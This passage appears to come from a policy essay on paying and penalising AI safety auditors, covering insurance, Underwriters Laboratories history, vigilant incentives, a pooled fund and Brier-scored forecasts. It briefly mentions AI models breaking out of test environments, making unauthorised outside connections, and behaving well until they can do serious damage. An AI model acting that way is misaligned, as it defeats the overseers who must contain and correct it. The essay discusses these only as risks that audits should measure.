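| Gave a reassurance that proved wrong, after doing the stated tests and describing the gaps | No penalty, but the reassurance stays on the same record |
| Gave a reassurance based on tests nobody ran, or left out a known danger | Loss of accreditation, a fine, and possibly damages |
| Invented evidence for a warning | The same as for a false reassurance |

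If the law penalised only careless reassurances, auditors would be tempted to warn about everything or to withhold their opinions, as the credit rating agencies did in 2010. Applying the same standard of care to warnings and reassurances would remove most of that temptation.

The timing of checks on an auditor's work also matters. Suppose an auditor can save $200,000 by skipping a difficult test. If an inspector examines one audit in five at random and always notices a skipped test, a penalty above $1 million makes skipping unprofitable. If inspectors look only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, which would bankrupt a small firm.

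Random inspections would therefore make moderate penalties effective, and they would also reach auditors whose clients had avoided a catastrophe by luck. Inspectors could start with the files that California will require auditors to keep, without waiting for a catastrophe or deciding how likely one had been. They would catch an auditor who skipped a test or hid its result, but would be much less likely to catch one who ran every test and then called a worrying result "low risk" to please a client.

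## Proposals to make evaluators pay for error or earn by accuracy

Auditors can run every test and still draw conclusions that are too reassuring. One way to discourage this is to make their income depend on whether their conclusions were right. Compulsory insurance would make evaluators pay for harm they failed to foresee, and a scheme called "vigilant incentives" would take back an auditor's payment after a missed danger. A pooled fund would do less, since it would only stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. For each proposal, it matters whether evaluators are penalized for false alarms as well as missed dangers, and whether the scheme still works if the harm never happens.

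### Insurers as evaluators

In his AI Frontiers essay, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, recommends compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would judge how dangerous a developer's work was, set a premium, and pay the victims if the developer caused harm. It could hire the same specialists a private certifier would, or pay an outside firm to do the evaluation. Either way, the evaluators would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

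Each policy would last a year and cover the whole developer instead of a single model. Starting a very large new training run or releasing a model for anyone to download would trigger a new assessment. The insurer could require safety fixes as a condition of cover and charge more when evidence was limited, so developers would save money by making their systems easier to evaluate. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to decide which models were safe.

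Insurers can lose by underestimating a risk or by overestimating it. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs $500 million, so a fair premium is $10 million a year. An insurer that estimates the chance at 1% might charge $5 million, and would then lose $5 million a year on average. One that estimates it at 4% would ask for $20 million and probably lose the client to a competitor.

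In practice, insurers are punished less reliably for charging too little than for charging too much. An insurer that charges too much loses the client at once, but if the true risk is 2% a year, one that charges too little has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Developers will also tend to choose the lowest quote, so if three insurers honestly estimate the risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, the one that underestimated it gets the contract. Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for this, but a newcomer trying to win business may not.

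### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers funded its start in Chicago in 1894, after the electric wiring at the 1893 World's Fair alarmed them. Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to these insurers, who paid for its mistakes when buildings burned.

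The history partly supports him. According to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, the insurers stopped funding UL directly after 22 years, once testing fees from manufacturers covered the costs. UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2016), dates the financial split to 1917. But manufacturers had started paying well before then. Schulte (2011), in *Fire Protection History-Part 49*, reprints a 1912 speech in which the president of the insurers' national board said that the insurers had paid for UL's buildings while manufacturers paid for testing their own products.

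For at least five years, UL took fees from the companies it judged while it still had the insurers' support, and it seems to have remained strict. Manufacturers paid whatever the result, and only about half of products passed. Electric irons became popular after 1912 but often started fires, and Wernick reports that UL did not list one until 1926. Being strict also had risks. In December 1911 a fire hose maker sued the insurers' board, claiming that the board had damaged its business and was an illegal monopoly.

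The insurers' influence also outlasted their funding. Prominent insurers sat on the councils that reviewed UL's findings, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. This suggests that a tester can take fees from the companies it tests if people who would lose money from a bad test can overrule its findings.

Weil thinks UL still works today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure, so they want a serious test. Much of the danger from AI falls on people who didn't buy the product and have no such influence over the developer. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, instead attributes UL's power to the many local building codes that had made its standards law and to large retailers that demanded suppliers meet private safety standards. If he is right, UL could be strict partly because manufacturers couldn't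 sell their products without its approval. Cheit also noted that little had been written about UL, most of it by UL's own staff, so its reputation for strictness deserves some caution.

An AI insurer would have little reason to look for harms that its policies didn't cover. Fire insurers, likewise, had good reason to find out whether asbestos burned, but they did not have to pay for lung disease. UL's first official report, in March 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper would not burn. UL acknowledges in its history that its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before people understood how deadly it was to inhale.

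### What AI insurance covers, and the effect of a cap

Insurers already sell cover for some AI risks. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. Insurers who cover hacking have extended their policies to security failures caused by AI and to deepfake fraud.

These policies mostly cover losses that a business could survive. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that worry AI safety researchers. Weil doesn't expect the market to fill this gap voluntarily, because a developer gains little by insuring against a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

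Requiring insurance by law could increase demand, but no private insurer could pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected cost to society is $500 million a year, but an insurer that can pay at most $1 billion expects to pay only $1 million a year.

| Most the insurer can pay | Insurer's expected payment each year | Share of society's expected loss |
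|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 2% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 20% |
| $500 billion | $500 million | 100% |

Now suppose that a $10 million precaution would halve the risk for a year. It would save society $250 million on average, but it would save an insurer with a $1 billion limit only $500,000, so that insurer has no financial reason to demand it. Even if the insurer ignored the risk, it would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim.

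Weil accepts this and proposes compulsory insurance only for harms that private insurers can afford to cover. He expects it to reduce catastrophic risk too, because many precautions against insurable harms also help prevent catastrophes. Better containment during tests, for example, would make another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely, and might also stop a much worse one. This argument is persuasive for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

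### Whether insurance makes companies safer

People with insurance have less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counteract it by monitoring clients, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover careless ones. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" think these efforts can make companies safer than they would be without insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that this happens often.

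Suppose an uninsured developer has a 2% yearly chance of an accident. After buying insurance it takes less care and the chance rises to 3%, but the insurer's safety conditions then bring it down to 2.5%. The insurer can truthfully claim to have cut its client's risk by a sixth, yet an accident is still more likely than it was without insurance.

Trout lists cases, collected by critics such as Abraham and Schwarcz, in which insurers charged too little to win business, failed to cooperate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. American law can also discourage insurers from taking on serious safety work for a client, because they may become liable to outsiders if they do it carelessly.

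Nobody has a large database of past claims for frontier AI, either. Such databases are central to the case for treating insurers as regulators, according to a Jotwell review of work by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was a record of satellite losses, and hacking while they were still collecting data on it. They can set a cautious price without knowing the exact probability of a loss. But being willing to set a price doesn't show that the price is accurate, and finding out could take decades.

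Insurers may also exaggerate some dangers. Each insurer wants its own clients to have fewer accidents, but *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group need risk to continue, since nobody would buy insurance in a perfectly safe world. The paper cites commentators who say that insurers have tried to slow the arrival of self-driving cars, partly by persuading the public that the cars are dangerous.

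Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance can make developers safer if the law requires cover for catastrophes but not for routine losses. Customers already punish developers for faulty products, so he expects insurers to improve safety most where a rare catastrophe would hurt third parties. He would have a single specialised insurer provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A single insurer would have no rivals to underbid it, and developers in a mutual would share one another's losses, which would give each a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. However, the evaluators would then work for an organisation owned by the developers, who might all prefer low premiums and undemanding inspections.

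### State backing and damages for near misses

Weil suggests several ways to cover losses above the insurer's limit. The government could pay part of them, as it does for terrorist attacks under a law that caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. Or all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, much as American nuclear operators must contribute after an accident at another operator's reactor.

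Government money would compensate victims, but it wouldn't improve the insurer's judgement. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would still expect to lose only $1 million from the catastrophe in the earlier example, whoever paid the other $499 billion. Developers might also take less care if they expected the government to pay. Sharing the cost among developers seems better for safety, because they would have more to lose and could press one another to be careful.

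Weil's most promising idea for rare catastrophes is to make developers pay for near misses. After an incident that could easily have been much worse, a court would award punitive damages, beyond compensation for the actual harm, to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Suppose that one in a hundred incidents of a certain kind would lead to the $500 billion catastrophe. A court could then charge the developer $5 billion for each near miss. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.1% and it always begins with such an incident, the yearly chance of an incident is 10%. Expected damages are then 0.10 × $5 billion = $500 million a year, the same as society's expected loss. An insurer liable for at most $1 billion would expect to pay about $100 million a year, a hundred times as much as before.

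Punitive damages for near misses would therefore give insurers a strong reason to care about a catastrophe that may never happen. But the court has to estimate how likely the incident was to become a catastrophe. If it decides on one in a hundred and the true figure is one in a thousand, the damages are ten times too high. Both sides would hire experts to argue about the kind of judgement that insurance was supposed to improve. Developers would also have more reason to hide incidents. And some American states don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so the developer would pay them there, even if the insurer had misjudged the risk.

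### Paying auditors unless they miss something

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use game theory to study how a government should pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. In their model, 50 auditors each decide whether to be thorough or superficial. A thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies in the main example, and a superficial one catches none. Being thorough costs the auditor one unit more.

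The 50 AI companies see what kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work. They compete in pairs to be first with a new technology. In one example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of disaster. If both companies are safe, each can expect half the prize, or 0.5. An unsafe company competing against a safe one expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is more than it would expect by being safe. But if both are unsafe, each expects only 0.3.

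A thorough auditor changes this because the companies it catches must slow to half the safe speed. A company that cuts corners against a safe competitor now expects about 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe. The problem is persuading auditors to be thorough.

Bova et al. compare several ways to pay auditors. A flat payment goes to every auditor. A bounty goes only to auditors who catch an unsafe company. Under vigilant incentives, every auditor receives the payment, but the government takes it back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. The table shows an auditor's expected profit when the payment is 1.2 units. Each cell gives the figure for a thorough auditor, then for a superficial one.

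| How the companies behave | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Thorough auditors do better than superficial ones only under vigilant incentives, and only when companies adjust to the auditor they have, which is also when thoroughness does the most good. A bounty fails because companies behave well as soon as they see a thorough auditor, so the auditor has nobody to catch. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can have the same effect if it gives the most credit to auditors who find the most unsafe behaviour.

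Auditors and companies in the model tend to copy whoever is earning more, and occasionally try something else, rather than working all this out in advance. Over time, vigilant incentives lead many auditors to become thorough and many companies to become safe, though some auditors grow complacent and some unsafe behaviour returns. The scheme helps when society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to neglect safety. If the risk is low and developing safely is very slow, the scheme can do harm by delaying useful technology, especially if the payment is too generous.

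Some of the assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The benefits are weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. The government must also be able to force every company to have an auditor.

The most demanding assumption is that the government finds whatever a superficial auditor missed. Suppose it finds a missed danger only with probability d, and companies are safe only when their auditor is thorough. If the payment is g, a thorough auditor earns g − 1, while a superficial one expects to keep g(1 − d). Being thorough is more profitable only when

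g − 1 > g(1 − d), or g > 1/d.

If the government finds every missed danger, any payment above the extra cost of a thorough audit is enough. If it finds one in a hundred, the payment must be more than 100 times that cost. When the extra cost is $500,000, the government would have to pay over $50 million per audit. Bova et al. acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

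The government could look for unsafe conduct, such as a disabled safeguard or a dangerous test result that nobody acted on, instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Vigilant incentives could therefore work even when no harm has occurred, as long as someone has defined in advance what counts as unsafe and can check for it.

Bova et al. deal less well with false alarms. An auditor who called every company unsafe without looking would never miss a danger, so they would always keep the payment. This can't happen in the model because its auditors can't invent findings. Bova et al. mention faked findings as a danger of bounties, but their own rule would also need protection against them. The government could also take back the payment when a second team, chosen at random, can't reproduce a finding.

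Bova et al. also tried fining negligent auditors. A large enough fine almost eliminated superficial auditing except where the risk was very low. But they warn that thorough auditors may leave the market if they are likely to be fined for honest mistakes.

### A common fund for assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at the time of the proposal. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, $30 million would buy 50 to 100 limited audits.

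An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and developers who retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. This is practical, but it would give the developers' industry body early influence over the rules.

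The fund would weaken each developer's influence over its evaluator. An evaluator that would lose 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a missed danger and 4 in business for any warning stays silent until the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If five developers had equal influence over the fund, and only the developer that received the warning objected to a harsh evaluator, the expected loss of business might fall from 4 to 0.8. That would lower the warning threshold to (1 + 0.8)/(1 + 9) = 18%. But if all five disliked harsh evaluators, the threshold would stay at 50%. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could also threaten to leave the fund.

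Pooled payment by itself doesn't penalize either kind of error. It resembles the flat payment in the game-theoretic model, under which a superficial auditor earns more than a thorough one. The Gujarat experiment did not test pooled fees on their own, so it doesn't show whether a fund alone would help. But a fund removes a reason for bias without anyone having to know the right answer, so it works equally well whether or not the harm ever happens.

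Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers and insure them. Its members therefore had to pay for explosions that their inspectors failed to prevent. The proposed AI fund would include inspections but not insurance. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will later charge less to developers with good assessments, though they expect this to be difficult for harms that could affect the whole world at once.

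### Adding recorded probabilities

These schemes could correct some of each other's weaknesses. A fund could assign assessors at random and pay them enough to do thorough work. The government could take the payment back if they missed a danger or invented a finding. Insurers could use the assessments to set premiums, and would pay for ordinary accidents whose risk they had underestimated.

Assessors could also record probabilities for claims that someone will be able to check within a few months. For example:

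- A second team will get the model to break out of its test environment within 200 hours of work.
- A full search of last quarter's records will find an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.
- The model will solve more than half of a new set of hacking tasks.

Suppose the fund pays a bonus of $500,000 × (1 − S), where S is the assessor's average Brier score. An assessor who thinks that each claim has a 20% chance of being true expects to earn $20,000 less by reporting 0% every time than by reporting 20%. Reporting 40% every time would lose the same amount, so the bonus penalises exaggeration and false reassurance equally. The fund still has to work properly, because if a developer could offer the assessor more than $20,000 in future business, that would outweigh the penalty.

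Scores would become informative after fairly few claims. With 20 independent claims, each with a 20% chance of being true, an assessor who reported 20% for each would have about a 79% chance of scoring better than one who always reported zero. Someone other than the assessor should choose the claims, since assessors could otherwise pick easy ones.

Recorded probabilities would also make disagreements visible. If an assessor gives a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, the expected loss is $5 million. An insurer who asks for $25 million to cover it may know something the assessor doesn't, or may just be adding a large margin for uncertainty. Either explanation would be useful to a regulator.

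Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe would remain unscored. An assessor could predict every break-in and test result well and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the probability that AI will kill millions of people. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that a good short-term score would be weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophe. Scores also would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, as with asbestos.

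Warnings that people act on would be hard to score too. If an assessor gives a model a 30% chance of causing a serious break-in without a new safeguard, and the developer adds the safeguard, nobody finds out whether 30% was right. The fund could ask a second team to test the model without the safeguard on a sealed network. That would show whether the model could break in, but not whether anyone would have used it to do so.
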